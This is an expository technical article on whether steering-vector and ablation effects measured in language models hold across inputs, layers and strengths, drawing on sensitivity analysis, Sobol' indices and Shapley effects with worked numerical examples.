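# Local versus global validity of linear steering and ablation results in language models

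## How averaged directions are used, and what it means for their effect to hold

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and computes the next word from them. Researchers can change a model's behaviour by editing those numbers while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. A common method finds a direction by averaging the activations over prompts that show some behaviour, such as flattery or refusal, and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. Adding this direction to the activations should increase the behaviour, and removing it should reduce the behaviour. Experimenters usually check this on a few dozen or a few hundred prompts similar to the original ones, at one layer and a handful of strengths. The question of local versus global validity is whether the effect holds beyond those conditions.

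### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector for each one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model used often in steering research, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

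Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a small feed-forward network made of neurons. Attention heads bring in information from the current and earlier positions, while the MLP works on the current position alone. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes both as adding their results to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. Many experiments track just two logits, using the logit difference, which is the score for one answer token minus the score for a competing one.

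The residual stream is a running sum, so an experimenter can add a vector to it, and the later layers will process that vector along with everything else. Those layers are not linear, so doubling the added vector does not necessarily double the change in the logits.

### From contrasting prompts to a direction

The standard procedure is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Take a question about short-sightedness that Braun uses as an illustration: would the model prefer (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now? The experimenter writes the question out twice, once ending in "B", the short-sighted answer, and once ending in "A". The model processes both texts. The experimenter records the residual stream at the answer letter, at one chosen layer, and subtracts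 the second recording from the first. Repeating this over N questions and averaging gives

v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)],

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ the answer that shows the behaviour, yᵢ⁻ the other answer and h the recorded activation. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, hence the name difference-in-means direction.

Pairing the texts cancels what they share, including the topic and the wording, but not the answer letter, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter stood for the behaviour. When no matched pairs exist, researchers can compare two separate sets of prompts, or fall back on subtracting the mean of the whole dataset, a heuristic that *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. Subtracting the dataset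 mean gives the same direction but a shorter vector, (1 − p)v, where p is the share of the dataset that shows the behaviour.

Methods also vary in which activations they use. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) averages activations over all the tokens of a prompt instead of reading one position. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) computes a candidate vector for every layer and token position and then picks one. In every version, averaging discards the variation among the individual differences. A set of pairs that all differ by exactly v yields the same steering vector as a set whose differences point in many directions but average to v.

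### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. With the raw vector, α = 1 moves the activation by the average gap between the two sets of examples. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it only at the last one.

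The value of α is hard to interpret without knowing how the vector was scaled. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* scales the vector to length one, so α is the distance the activation moves. Even when vectors within a layer have equal length, α values are not comparable across layers or models, because the scale of the residual stream changes with depth and architecture. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also reports the size of the added vector relative to the typical size of the residual stream at that layer.

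Directional ablation removes the component of an activation h along a direction v. It replaces h with h − (u·h)u, where u = v/‖v‖ is the unit vector along v.

A two-dimensional example shows both operations. Suppose the examples that show a behaviour have activations (5, 6) and (3, 4), and their counterparts have (1, 0) and (1, 2). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so v = (3, 4), its length is 5, and u = (0.6, 0.8). For a new input with h = (2, 1), steering at α = 1 gives (5, 5). Ablation subtracts 2u, because u·h = 2, and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. For another input with h = (1, 3), u·h = 3 and ablation gives (−0.8, 0.6). Steering moves both inputs by 5 units, while ablation moves the first by 2 and the second by 3.

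In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) object to treating these two edits as tests of the same thing. Addition uses the vector's length, while ablation uses only the line along which the vector points. Their example is an experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who both added and ablated a refusal vector and took the two successes as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that success with one edit is not automatically evidence about the other. The arithmetic above supports their argument.

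### Ablating and patching components

Researchers also use component ablation, which replaces the output of an attention head, neuron or layer with an uninformative value: zero, an average over a dataset, or the output on another prompt (resampling).

The measured effect of ablating a head depends on what replaces its output. Suppose the stream h = (2, 1) is the sum of one head's output, (1, 2), and everything else, (1, −1), and the logit difference is the sum of the two coordinates, 3. Setting the head's output to zero leaves (1, −1) and a logit difference of 0. Replacing it with an average output of (0, 1) gives 1, and replacing it with a resampled output of (−1, 0) gives −1. The head therefore appears to contribute 3, 2 or 4 on the same input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has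 no special meaning for an activation, and prefer values from a deliberately chosen second prompt.

That last option is activation patching. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the patch can reveal only components that handle the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore state that patching results apply to the prompt distribution used and don't establish how the model behaves outside it.

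Directional patching is a hybrid method that replaces only the activation's component along u with the component from another input. Patching from the input at (1, 3) into the input at (2, 1) raises that component from 2 to 3 and gives (2.6, 1.8).

### Three claims about one effect

Write m(x, α) for the logit difference on input x at strength α. The effect of steering is then

E(x, α) = m(x, α) − m(x, 0).

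It is a function of two arguments, and "the vector works" can mean at least three things about it at a given positive α:

- The average claim: E(x, α), averaged over inputs, is positive.
- The sign claim: E(x, α) is positive on nearly every input.
- The size claim: E(x, α) is positive and has nearly the same value on every input.

If four inputs have effects of 5, 5, −2 and −2, the average effect is 1.5, but half the effects have the wrong sign. Effects of 0.1, 0.1, 2.9 and 2.9 also average 1.5 and satisfy the sign claim, though two of them are close to zero. The size claim requires effects that are all close to the average, such as 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6. All three cases look the same in a table of averages. The same claims apply to ablation, except that there is no α and the intended sign is usually negative.

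The claim about effect size also depends on the measurement scale. Panickssery and colleagues score the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, so steering can add at most 0.05 when that probability is already 0.95. Tan and colleagues chose the logit difference partly because they expected it to respond more linearly to steering.

Different uses require different claims. A researcher asking whether a direction is related to sycophancy needs only the average claim. An engineer who wants a vector to suppress a dangerous behaviour in every conversation needs at least the sign claim, and setting one strength in advance for all users requires something close to the size claim. The main multiple-choice results for contrastive activation addition are averages over 50 held-out questions per behaviour, so they support the average claim. Tan and colleagues scored inputs one at a time and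 found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs in some datasets.

### Local and global validity

An effect has local validity if it holds near the inputs and settings where it was measured. It has global validity if it holds across the target distribution and as other factors vary. The target distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, over which the claim is supposed to hold, such as the questions in one benchmark or everything users type into a chat assistant in a month. Frequencies matter because a vector that fails on programming questions will fail more often in a product whose users ask more of them. Each of the three claims can be local or global independently of the others. For example, a vector might have a positive average effect everywhere but a reliable sign only on questions like those used to compute it.

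Results for word vectors can depend heavily on the test set. GloVe, a 2014 system, scored 75% on one set of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" and below 30% on a larger one. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that a claim about linear structure has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

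Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) report a comparison closer to steering in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They computed a difference-in-means direction for sentiment from templated one-line film reviews, then applied directional patching in pythia-1.4b, a small open model. The patch shifted the logit difference by 73.9% on templated reviews with new adjectives and by 27.5% on real reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The share of inputs on which the logit difference changed sign fell from 81.8% to 17.4%. Patching a random direction shifted the logit difference by only 0.4% on the templated reviews and 0.1% on the real ones. The sentiment direction clearly carries sentiment outside the template, so the claim about its average effect holds there too, but the effect is much smaller.

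Conditions other than the inputs can also vary. The table compares the conditions of one experiment, in which Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat on multiple-choice questions, with those a broader claim would have to cover.

| Factor | In the experiment | In a broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Seven behaviours, each with its own questions | Ordinary requests on any subject |
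| Template | A question with options (A) and (B) | Free text, dialogue, other formats |
| System prompt | None, one encouraging the behaviour, one discouraging it | Whatever instructions a deployer writes |
| Token position | Vector from the answer letter, added after the prompt | Other positions, long replies |
| Strength | −1, 0 and +1 | Values between and beyond |
| Layer | 13 | Neighbouring layers |
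| Other components | Running normally | Some ablated, steered or retrained |

Changing only the system prompt can change a vector's average effect. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, adding the vector raised the average probability of the matching answer by 0.26 with no system prompt (from 0.57 to 0.83), by 0.14 with the encouraging prompt and by 0.06 with the discouraging one. The 0.14 increase may be smaller partly because the score started at 0.79 and had less room to rise, but that cannot explain the 0.06 increase, where the score started at 0.53. For sycophancy, adding the vector lowered the average by 0.03 or 0.04 in all three conditions. With 50 questions, drops this small could be noise, but there is no sign of the intended increase.

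Another problem is that experimenters choose the steering strength and layer by looking at results. Panickssery and colleagues swept every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They also limited the strength after larger values degraded the text. This is sensible engineering, but it means the published effect was measured at favourable settings. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) guards against one form of this problem by fixing direction, layer, position and strength before testing any new answer format, and uses random vectors of equal length as controls.

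Heimersheim and Nanda report that when researchers ablate certain attention heads, backup heads partly compensate. The effect of removing one head therefore depends on whether the others are intact (an interaction effect).

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for these methods is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in activation space. The hypothesis has a weak version, which covers some concepts, and a strong version, which covers all or nearly all of them.

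Neither version covers what happens to the output when someone moves the activation along the direction. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation, meaning that a linear function of the activation can recover the concept, from its use, meaning that the rest of the network relies on it to produce the output. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Braun likewise lists two additional properties, that the same direction should work in every context and that more of it should always mean more of the concept.

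The final embedding, the vector that feeds directly into the logits, is the one place where a concept's encoding does determine whether steering works across contexts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proved in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that if a concept has a suitable direction there, adding it raises the probability of the target concept in every context. Because the logits are linear in that vector, the logit difference between any fixed pair of words, such as "king" and "queen", shifts by exactly the same amount on every input. But steering generally works best in the middle layers, as Lee and colleagues point out, and the theorem does not cover those layers.

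The effect of a steering vector can depend on the input even if concepts are encoded perfectly linearly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They keep fixed linear directions for concepts and drop only the assumption that independent concepts have orthogonal directions. In their model, the same steering vector promotes a concept on one input and suppresses or delays it on another, depending on which other concepts are mixed in. The derivation does not establish whether real networks have this geometry.

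A single neuron is enough to show the same thing. The vector v is still (3, 4), and the logit difference is the sum of the two coordinates minus 5, or zero if that is negative. Steering at α = 1 adds 7 to the sum on every input. The logit difference rises by the full 7 for an input at (6, 2), by 5 for one at (2, 1), and not at all for one at (−5, −3).

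## What sensitivity analysis shows about measurements taken around one point

In the single-neuron example above, the effect of one steering vector depended on the input. An experimenter who tested only inputs on which the vector had its full effect would have measured that effect correctly but drawn the wrong general conclusion. People who simulate the climate, batteries or diseases have the same problem. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each input, deals with this problem.

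In sensitivity analysis, a model is any function Y = f(X₁, …, X_d) that turns a set of factors into a number. In a steering experiment, Y is the change in the logit difference, and the factors are the prompt, the layer, the steering strength and whatever else can vary.

### Local, one-at-a-time and global analysis

A local analysis measures how sensitive the output Y is to the factors at one point in the space of factor values. The simplest way is to take the derivative of Y with respect to one factor at that point. One-at-a-time analysis starts with all the factors at baseline values, then moves each one up and down in turn while holding the others at baseline. A global analysis takes measurements across the whole space, usually varying all the factors together.

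Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, distinguish the location of the measurements in the input space from the number of factors changed between runs. The Morris method changes one factor at a time but is global because it does so from many starting points. Raising two factors together by 10% around a single baseline is still local. Critics of one-at-a-time analysis usually mean the version with a single baseline, and the term has that meaning below.

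Qian and Mahdi try out each method on a small model, Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, in which every factor lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of the factors depends on the baseline. With all factors at 0.1, X₄ looks far more important than X₁, because raising X₄ by 10% raises Y by 8.33%, while raising X₁ by 10% raises Y by only 1.75%. With all factors at 0.9, X₁ would rank first, because the slope of Y with respect to X₁ is 2X₁, which grows from 0.2 at the first baseline to 1.8 at the second, while the slope for X₄ is 1 everywhere. The ranking can't change this way in a linear model, because each slope is constant.

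### How common one-at-a-time analysis is

In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed articles from 2012 to 2017 on sensitivity analysis of models under uncertainty. They took the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas from the Scopus database, read 324 papers and kept 280. In 57 of these, the researchers varied one factor at a time in a clearly nonlinear model. In another 125, the reviewers could not tell what the method was or whether the model was linear.

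The share of papers with an inadequate method depends on how the 125 unclear papers are counted. If all of them were sound, the share is 20% (57 of 280). Leaving them out gives 37% (57 of 155), and counting them as flawed gives 65% (182 of 280). The last figure measures poor reporting as much as poor method, so 20% to 37% seems the fairer range. The share may be higher in the wider literature, because these were highly cited papers, which Saltelli and colleagues expected to be at least as good as the average. Where they could identify the type of sensitivity analysis, 42% of cases were one-at-a-time and 58% were global.

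Some fields still rarely use global methods. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) reviewed 131 papers on real options, a method of valuing the freedom to delay or alter an investment. Of these papers, 66% used one-at-a-time analysis, 22% used two-at-a-time analysis, and only four used a global method. Kozlova and Yeomans point out that even a formula as simple as quantity × price contains an interaction, because the effect of a price change depends on the quantity sold.

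Saltelli and colleagues also list reasons why modellers keep varying one factor at a time, and most of them carry over to steering. If only one factor moved, any change in the output must have come from that factor. Modellers also trust their baseline and prefer to stay near it. Moving more factors makes a simulation more likely to crash, much as large steering strengths make a language model produce broken text.

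### The volume argument

The standard criticism of one-at-a-time analysis is geometric. Let three factors each range over an interval of length 1, so that the possible settings form a cube with the baseline at its centre. Moving one factor by up to ½ reaches the centre of a face but never a corner. Every point reached in this way lies inside the ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces, and that ball fills π/6, or about half, of the cube. In d dimensions the share is

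π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial (Γ(6) = 5! = 120). For d = 10 the share is π⁵/(1,024 × 120), about 0.0025. The ball shrinks relative to the cube because the corners move away. The faces stay ½ from the centre in any number of dimensions, but the corners are √d/2 away, which is 0.87 in three dimensions and 1.58 in ten.

Even 0.0025 overstates the fraction of the space that one-at-a-time changes explore. Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues (2025), in *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model*, a study of battery simulations, note that these changes run only along lines through the ball's centre, which form a shape known as a hypercross.

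Most factors in a steering experiment are categories, so one can count their combinations. The earlier table lists seven factors for the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. If each could take three values, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. A one-at-a-time design tests 15 of them, the baseline plus two changes for each factor.

An experimenter who has explored little of the space may still know how Y behaves everywhere. If Y is a sum of separate functions, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + …, sweeping each factor once over its full range determines Y completely, no matter how many factors there are or how curved the functions are. The unexplored volume matters only to the extent that the factors interact, so the experimenter needs a measure of how much they interact.

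### Splitting the variance between factors

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', are such a measure. They assume that the factors are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others. With two factors, let f₀ be the average of Y and define

f₁ = E[Y | X₁] − f₀,

f₂ = E[Y | X₂] − f₀,

f₁₂ = Y − f₀ − f₁ − f₂.

E[Y | X₁] is the average of Y over X₂ with X₁ held fixed. So f₁ is the average effect of X₁, f₂ is the average effect of X₂, and f₁₂ is the interaction effect, which is what remains of Y after subtracting its mean and the two average effects. Both f₁ and f₂ average to zero. Because the factors are independent, f₁₂ also averages to zero over either factor when the other is held fixed at any value.

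The variance of Y is the average of (f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂)². Multiplying out the square produces cross terms, and these all vanish. E[f₁f₂] equals E[f₁]·E[f₂], again because of independence, and both of those averages are zero. E[f₁f₁₂] is zero because at any fixed X₁ the first function is a constant and the second averages to zero, and the same goes for E[f₂f₁₂]. That leaves

Var(Y) = Var(f₁) + Var(f₂) + Var(f₁₂).

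Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the general version for d factors, which has one term for every non-empty set of factors, 2^d − 1 in total. Each term is the average of Y given the factors in the set, minus the constant f₀ and the terms for all smaller non-empty sets inside it.

Two indices summarise the terms for each factor. The first-order index is

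S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y),

the share of the variance that X_i explains alone. The total index is

S_Ti = E[Var(Y | all factors but X_i)] / Var(Y),

the share that would remain, on average, if one knew the value of every factor except X_i. What remains is every term of the decomposition that contains X_i. The gap S_Ti − S_i is therefore the share due to interactions between X_i and other factors. A total index of zero means that X_i has no influence, but a first-order index of zero does not.

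In Qian and Mahdi's small model, with independent factors spread evenly from 0 to 1, X₁ has a first-order index of 0.40 and X₄ has one of 0.38. X₁ is therefore slightly stronger over the full range, although it looked almost five times weaker than X₄ at the baseline of 0.1. Neither interacts with any other factor, so their total indices equal their first-order indices. The model multiplies X₂ and X₃ together, so each has a higher total index (0.13) than first-order index (0.09).

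### A vector that works on average and fails on half the inputs

A steering vector of strength α might change the logit difference by Y = α(1 + 1.5x), where x is a property of the input that equals +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. An input's steerability is the slope of the logit difference as α increases, which is 2.5 when x = +1 and −0.5 when x = −1. The mean steerability is 1, but half the inputs are anti-steerable, meaning the vector moves their behaviour in the opposite direction to the intended one.

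Let α be uniform on [−1, 1] and independent of x. Then E[α] = 0 and E[α²] = 1/3, and the indices follow in five steps.

- Variance of Y: the mean of Y is zero, so Var(Y) = E[α²] · E[(1 + 1.5x)²]. The second average is (2.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 3.25, and Var(Y) = 3.25/3 ≈ 1.083.
- First-order index of α: averaging over x at fixed α gives E[Y | α] = α, which has variance 1/3. The index is 0.333/1.083 ≈ 0.31.
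- First-order index of x: averaging over α at fixed x gives zero for both values of x. An average that never changes has no variance, so the index is 0.
- Total index of x: at fixed α, Y is either 2.5α or −0.5α. These values lie 1.5α on either side of α, so the variance is 2.25α². Its average over α is 0.75, and the index is 0.75/1.083 ≈ 0.69.
- Total index of α: at fixed x, the variance of Y is the squared slope times 1/3. Its average is 3.25/3, the whole of Var(Y), so the index is 1.

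An experimenter who plots the average effect against α sees a straight line with slope 1. That line accounts for 31% of the variance, and the interaction between α and x accounts for the other 69%. Comparing the average of Y between the two kinds of input would not reveal the interaction either, because both averages are zero.

The indices belong to the chosen ranges as well as to the function. If the experimenter only ever adds the vector, so that α runs from 0 to 1, the same formula gives quite different numbers:

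| Range of α | First-order, α | Total, α | First-order, x | Total, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

When all the strengths are positive, the positive and negative effects on a given input no longer cancel, so the first-order index of x reflects the difference between the two kinds of input.

*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) notes that Sobol' indices measure global importance and do not explain individual cases. They therefore do not count the inputs on which a vector backfires. Suppose 90% of inputs have a slope of 0.5 and 10% have a slope of 5.5. The mean slope is 1 and the mean squared slope is 3.25, as before. With α on [−1, 1], all four indices are therefore unchanged, even though no input is now anti-steerable. A large interaction between α and the input is enough to refute the claim that the effect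 has nearly the same size everywhere, but checking the effect's sign requires the slopes of individual inputs.

### What the usual steering or ablation experiment leaves out

In a typical steering experiment, the researcher fixes the layer, token position, template and system prompt, leaves all other components running normally, tries a few values of α, and averages over the test questions. This estimates E[Y | α] at one setting of everything else.

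The data contain no information about interactions between α and the factors held fixed. If the vector would backfire under another system prompt, reanalyzing the data cannot reveal it. Panickssery and colleagues could see that a discouraging system prompt weakened the effect on corrigibility only because they had tested every strength under every system prompt. However, researchers usually run every question at every strength, so the data do contain interactions between α and the question until averaging removes them. Keeping the slope for each question requires no extra runs.

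Tuning can go wrong for the same reason. A sweep over layers at one strength, followed by a sweep over strengths at the best layer found, will miss another layer that works better at a different strength.

For ablations, the closest match is a decomposition that Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, describe for the change between two particular points, with no averaging. Write f(∅) for the output when every component is intact, f(A) for the output after ablating component A, and f(A, B) for the output after ablating both A and B. The main effect of A and the interaction of A with B are

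φ_A = f(A) − f(∅),

φ_AB = f(A, B) − f(∅) − φ_A − φ_B.

The backup heads mentioned earlier show why the second term matters. Say the logit difference is 3 with both heads intact. Ablating head A lowers it only to 2.5, because B replaces most of A's contribution. Ablating B alone leaves it at 3, because B contributes nothing while A is intact. Ablating both lowers it to 0.5. The main effects are −0.5 and 0, and the interaction is −2. The two single ablations together account for only a fifth of the total drop, and B appears to have no effect in them.

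With ten components, the full decomposition has 1,023 terms, and single ablations measure ten of them. Researchers have begun to measure the rest in transformers. *Beyond Importance* (2026), for example, uses Sobol' indices.

Even a complete set of joint ablations on one prompt would be local, because the terms can differ on another prompt. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore recommend looking at individual cases before averaging them. They fitted a small neural network to 986 health-insurance premiums and compared the policyholders with the lowest and highest premiums at each age. A past organ transplant was the main reason for the difference, but only among people over 30.

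### Real inputs fill only a thin part of the space

Real activations occupy a thin part of the 4,096-dimensional cube, and the model's behavior in regions that no prompt reaches has little practical importance. The volume argument assumes that every unexplored setting could occur, so it overstates the problem if most of the unexplored 99.75% contains no real activations.

This is a good reason not to test a model on random vectors drawn from a cube. It is a weaker objection to the count of 15 combinations out of 2,187, because an experimenter can freely combine most layers, strengths and system prompts. It also doesn't show that a few dozen similar prompts cover the thin part. If only real inputs matter, the experimenter should sample them from the target distribution.

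The properties of real inputs depend on each other, though. Programming questions tend to contain blocks of code, and requests for poems are seldom multiple choice. The derivation above used independence twice, so it fails for factors like topic and template.

Treating the entire prompt as one factor partly solves the problem of dependent inputs. The experimenter assigns the strength and the layer, so these can be independent of the prompt even though the prompt's own properties depend on one another. The decomposition then holds exactly, as it does in the worked example. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, find such grouping unsatisfactory because an analyst may need an index for each factor. The grouped version is often enough to decide whether a vector works across the target distribution, but finding out why it fails on some prompts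 requires separating topic from template.

### Why dependence makes the split ambiguous

If X₁ and X₂ are always equal, then X₁ + X₂, 2X₁ and 2X₂ are the same quantity, and data cannot show which factor is responsible for it. Partial dependence creates a milder form of this ambiguity. Owen and Prieur consider a weighted sum of two normally distributed factors, each with variance 1. With both weights equal to 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formulas give f₁ = 1.5X₁, f₂ = 1.5X₂ and an interaction term f₁₂ = −0.5(X₁ + X₂), even though Y is just the sum of the two factors. The three terms have variances of 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, although the variance of Y is only 3.

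The Sobol' indices also lose their usual interpretation here. By Iooss and Prieur's formulas, each factor in this example has a first-order index of 0.75 and a total index of 0.25. The first-order indices sum to 1.5, and subtracting a factor's first-order index from its total index gives −0.5, which can't be a share of variance due to interactions. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) makes the general point that analysts can still estimate Sobol' indices for dependent inputs but can no longer read them as percentages.

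Adding a rule can make the decomposition unique again. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, require each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own factors. Exactly one decomposition obeys this rule if the factors range over a bounded box and their joint probability density stays between two positive limits throughout it. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove uniqueness under milder conditions, roughly that no group of factors completely determines another or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. Even with the rule, terms belonging to different factors can be correlated, their variances need not sum to Var(Y), and some ways of dividing the difference among the factors give a factor negative importance.

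A density with a positive lower limit is a strong assumption for text, because it rules out holes, meaning combinations that never occur even though each of their parts does. Owen and Prieur's simplest example has three possible inputs, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), so X₂ cannot change when X₁ is 1. Any collection of real prompts has holes like this. If no prompt in it asks for a poem in multiple-choice format, the collection contains no evidence about how a steering vector behaves on such requests.

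### Shapley effects and conditional resampling

Shapley effects are never negative, and they remain defined even when some combinations of factor values cannot occur. They are based on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are factors, and a group's earnings are the variance it explains, Var(E[Y | the group]). If the factors are added one at a time, the explained variance rises by some amount when X_i joins, and that amount depends on the order. The Shapley effect of X_i is the average rise over all possible orders, divided by Var(Y). The effects of all the factors sum to 1.

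For two factors the definition reduces to

Sh₁ = ½(1 + S₁ − S₂).

In the steering example with α on [−1, 1], the Shapley effect is ½(1 + 0.31 − 0) ≈ 0.65 for α and 0.35 for x. When factors are independent, as they are here, the method splits each interaction equally between the factors involved, so the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and the total index. In the example of two correlated factors, each has a Shapley effect of 0.5.

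Shapley effects divide the combined contribution of interaction and dependence among the inputs, without separating the two (Hirono and Goda, 2026, *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*). Iooss and Prieur give an example in which Y equals X₁, and X₂ is correlated with X₁ but plays no part in the function. X₂ still receives a Shapley effect of ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation, or 0.32 when ρ = 0.8.

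If a vector fails on programming questions whatever their format, format would still receive a sizeable Shapley effect, because such questions often contain blocks of code. Reformatting the prompts would not help. In Iooss and Prieur's example, the corresponding factor, X₂, has a total index of zero, which correctly indicates that changing it alone has no effect. A Shapley effect near zero is easier to interpret, because it means the factor contributes almost nothing, whether through interactions or through its dependence on other factors.

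Dependence between factors also changes how analysts should vary them. Analysts can swap some values between two random inputs when the factors are independent, but swapping dependent factors produces inputs from outside the target distribution, such as a request for a poem in a template that only programmers use. Conditional resampling avoids this by holding some factors at the values they have in a real input and redrawing the others from inputs that share those values. For example, to hold the topic at programming, analysts would draw templates from real programming questions.

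This can take a lot of computation. A Shapley effect requires resampling given many different subsets of the factors, and Hirono and Goda stress that drawing the rest of an input given an arbitrary part can be hard even when one can draw complete inputs. They run a separate Markov chain, a kind of guided random walk, for each subset formed by adding the factors one at a time in random order. They use the same random numbers in all the chains to reduce noise in the differences between subsets, and they add a correction for stopping the chains after a finite time. A fixed collection of prompts poses a more basic difficulty, because few or no prompts will match a given one in topic, length and system prompt at once.

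Conditional resampling also tests only combinations that already occur. This is appropriate for estimating how a vector performs for ordinary users, but it is not enough for a vector meant to suppress dangerous behaviour, because someone trying to get around it can write a new kind of prompt.

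## Mathematical conditions for one vector to work on every input

One vector can work on every input only if the layers after the injection point respond to it similarly each time. A Taylor expansion of the effect E(x, α) gives explicit conditions for this.

### The sign condition

Let g(x) be the gradient of the logit difference, meaning its slope with respect to each number in the activation of input x. Let H(x) be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the activation moves. For small α,

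E(x, α) ≈ α g(x)·v + ½α² vᵀH(x)v.

The first term is the linear forecast, and the second corrects for curvature. Both depend on the input. By Taylor's theorem, the linear forecast is off by at most ½α² times the largest absolute value of vᵀHv between the original activation and the steered one.

As α shrinks, the α² term shrinks faster than the linear term, so the slope g(x)·v determines the sign of the effect unless the slope is zero. A vector's effect therefore has the correct sign on every input at small strengths if g(x)·v > 0 for every x in the target distribution.

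Using a single strength for every input also requires some margin. Suppose g(x)·v is at least c > 0 on every input, and vᵀHv is at least −K, with K > 0, everywhere between the original and steered activations. Then E(x, α) ≥ αc − ½α²K, which is positive for every α between 0 and 2c/K.

A positive average effect is a much weaker condition. The average of g(x)·v over inputs equals ḡ·v, where ḡ is the average gradient, so it doesn't depend on how the individual gradients vary around ḡ. With v = (3, 4) again, an input with gradient (1, 0.5) has a slope of 5 and one with gradient (−1, 0.25) has a slope of −2. The average slope is positive, at 1.5, even though the vector pushes the second input the wrong way.

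The vector (0, 1) would work on both of these inputs, with slopes of 0.5 and 0.25. For some collections of inputs, no such vector exists. For example, if two inputs have exactly opposite gradients, any vector whose slope has the correct sign on one has the wrong sign on the other. For a finite set of inputs, a vector whose slope has the correct sign on all of them exists exactly when no weighted average of their gradients is zero.

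Contrastive activation addition computes v by averaging activations and never uses g(x), so it doesn't guarantee the correct sign even on the prompts that produced v.

### An effect that peaks and reverses

Suppose that the effect on one input is 2α − α², so the slope at α = 0 is 2 and vᵀHv is −2. At α = 0.5 the linear forecast is 1 and the true effect is 0.75. The effect peaks at α = 1, where it is 1 and the forecast is 2. It falls to zero at α = 2 and is negative beyond that. At α = 3 the forecast is 6 and the true effect is −3. An experimenter who tested this input only at α = 0.5 would have no reason to expect the effect to reverse.

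Averaging over inputs can hide the curvature completely. If the effect is 2α − α² on one input and 2α + α² on another, the average is exactly 2α, which plots as a straight line. The average stays on this line even at α = 3, where the individual effects are −3 and 15.

### Where the curvature comes from

Normalisation layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention block and MLP, and again before the logits. Suppose the model scales the activation to length one and computes the logit difference as the sum of its two coordinates. An input with activation (2, 1) has a logit difference of 1.342. Adding v = (3, 4) once gives (5, 5) and raises the logit difference to 1.414, but larger strengths bring it back down towards 1.4. An input with activation (1, 1) already has the highest possible logit difference, 1.414, so adding v at any positive strength lowers it. The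 slope along v is zero at (1, 1), so the sign of a small step's effect depends on the curvature.

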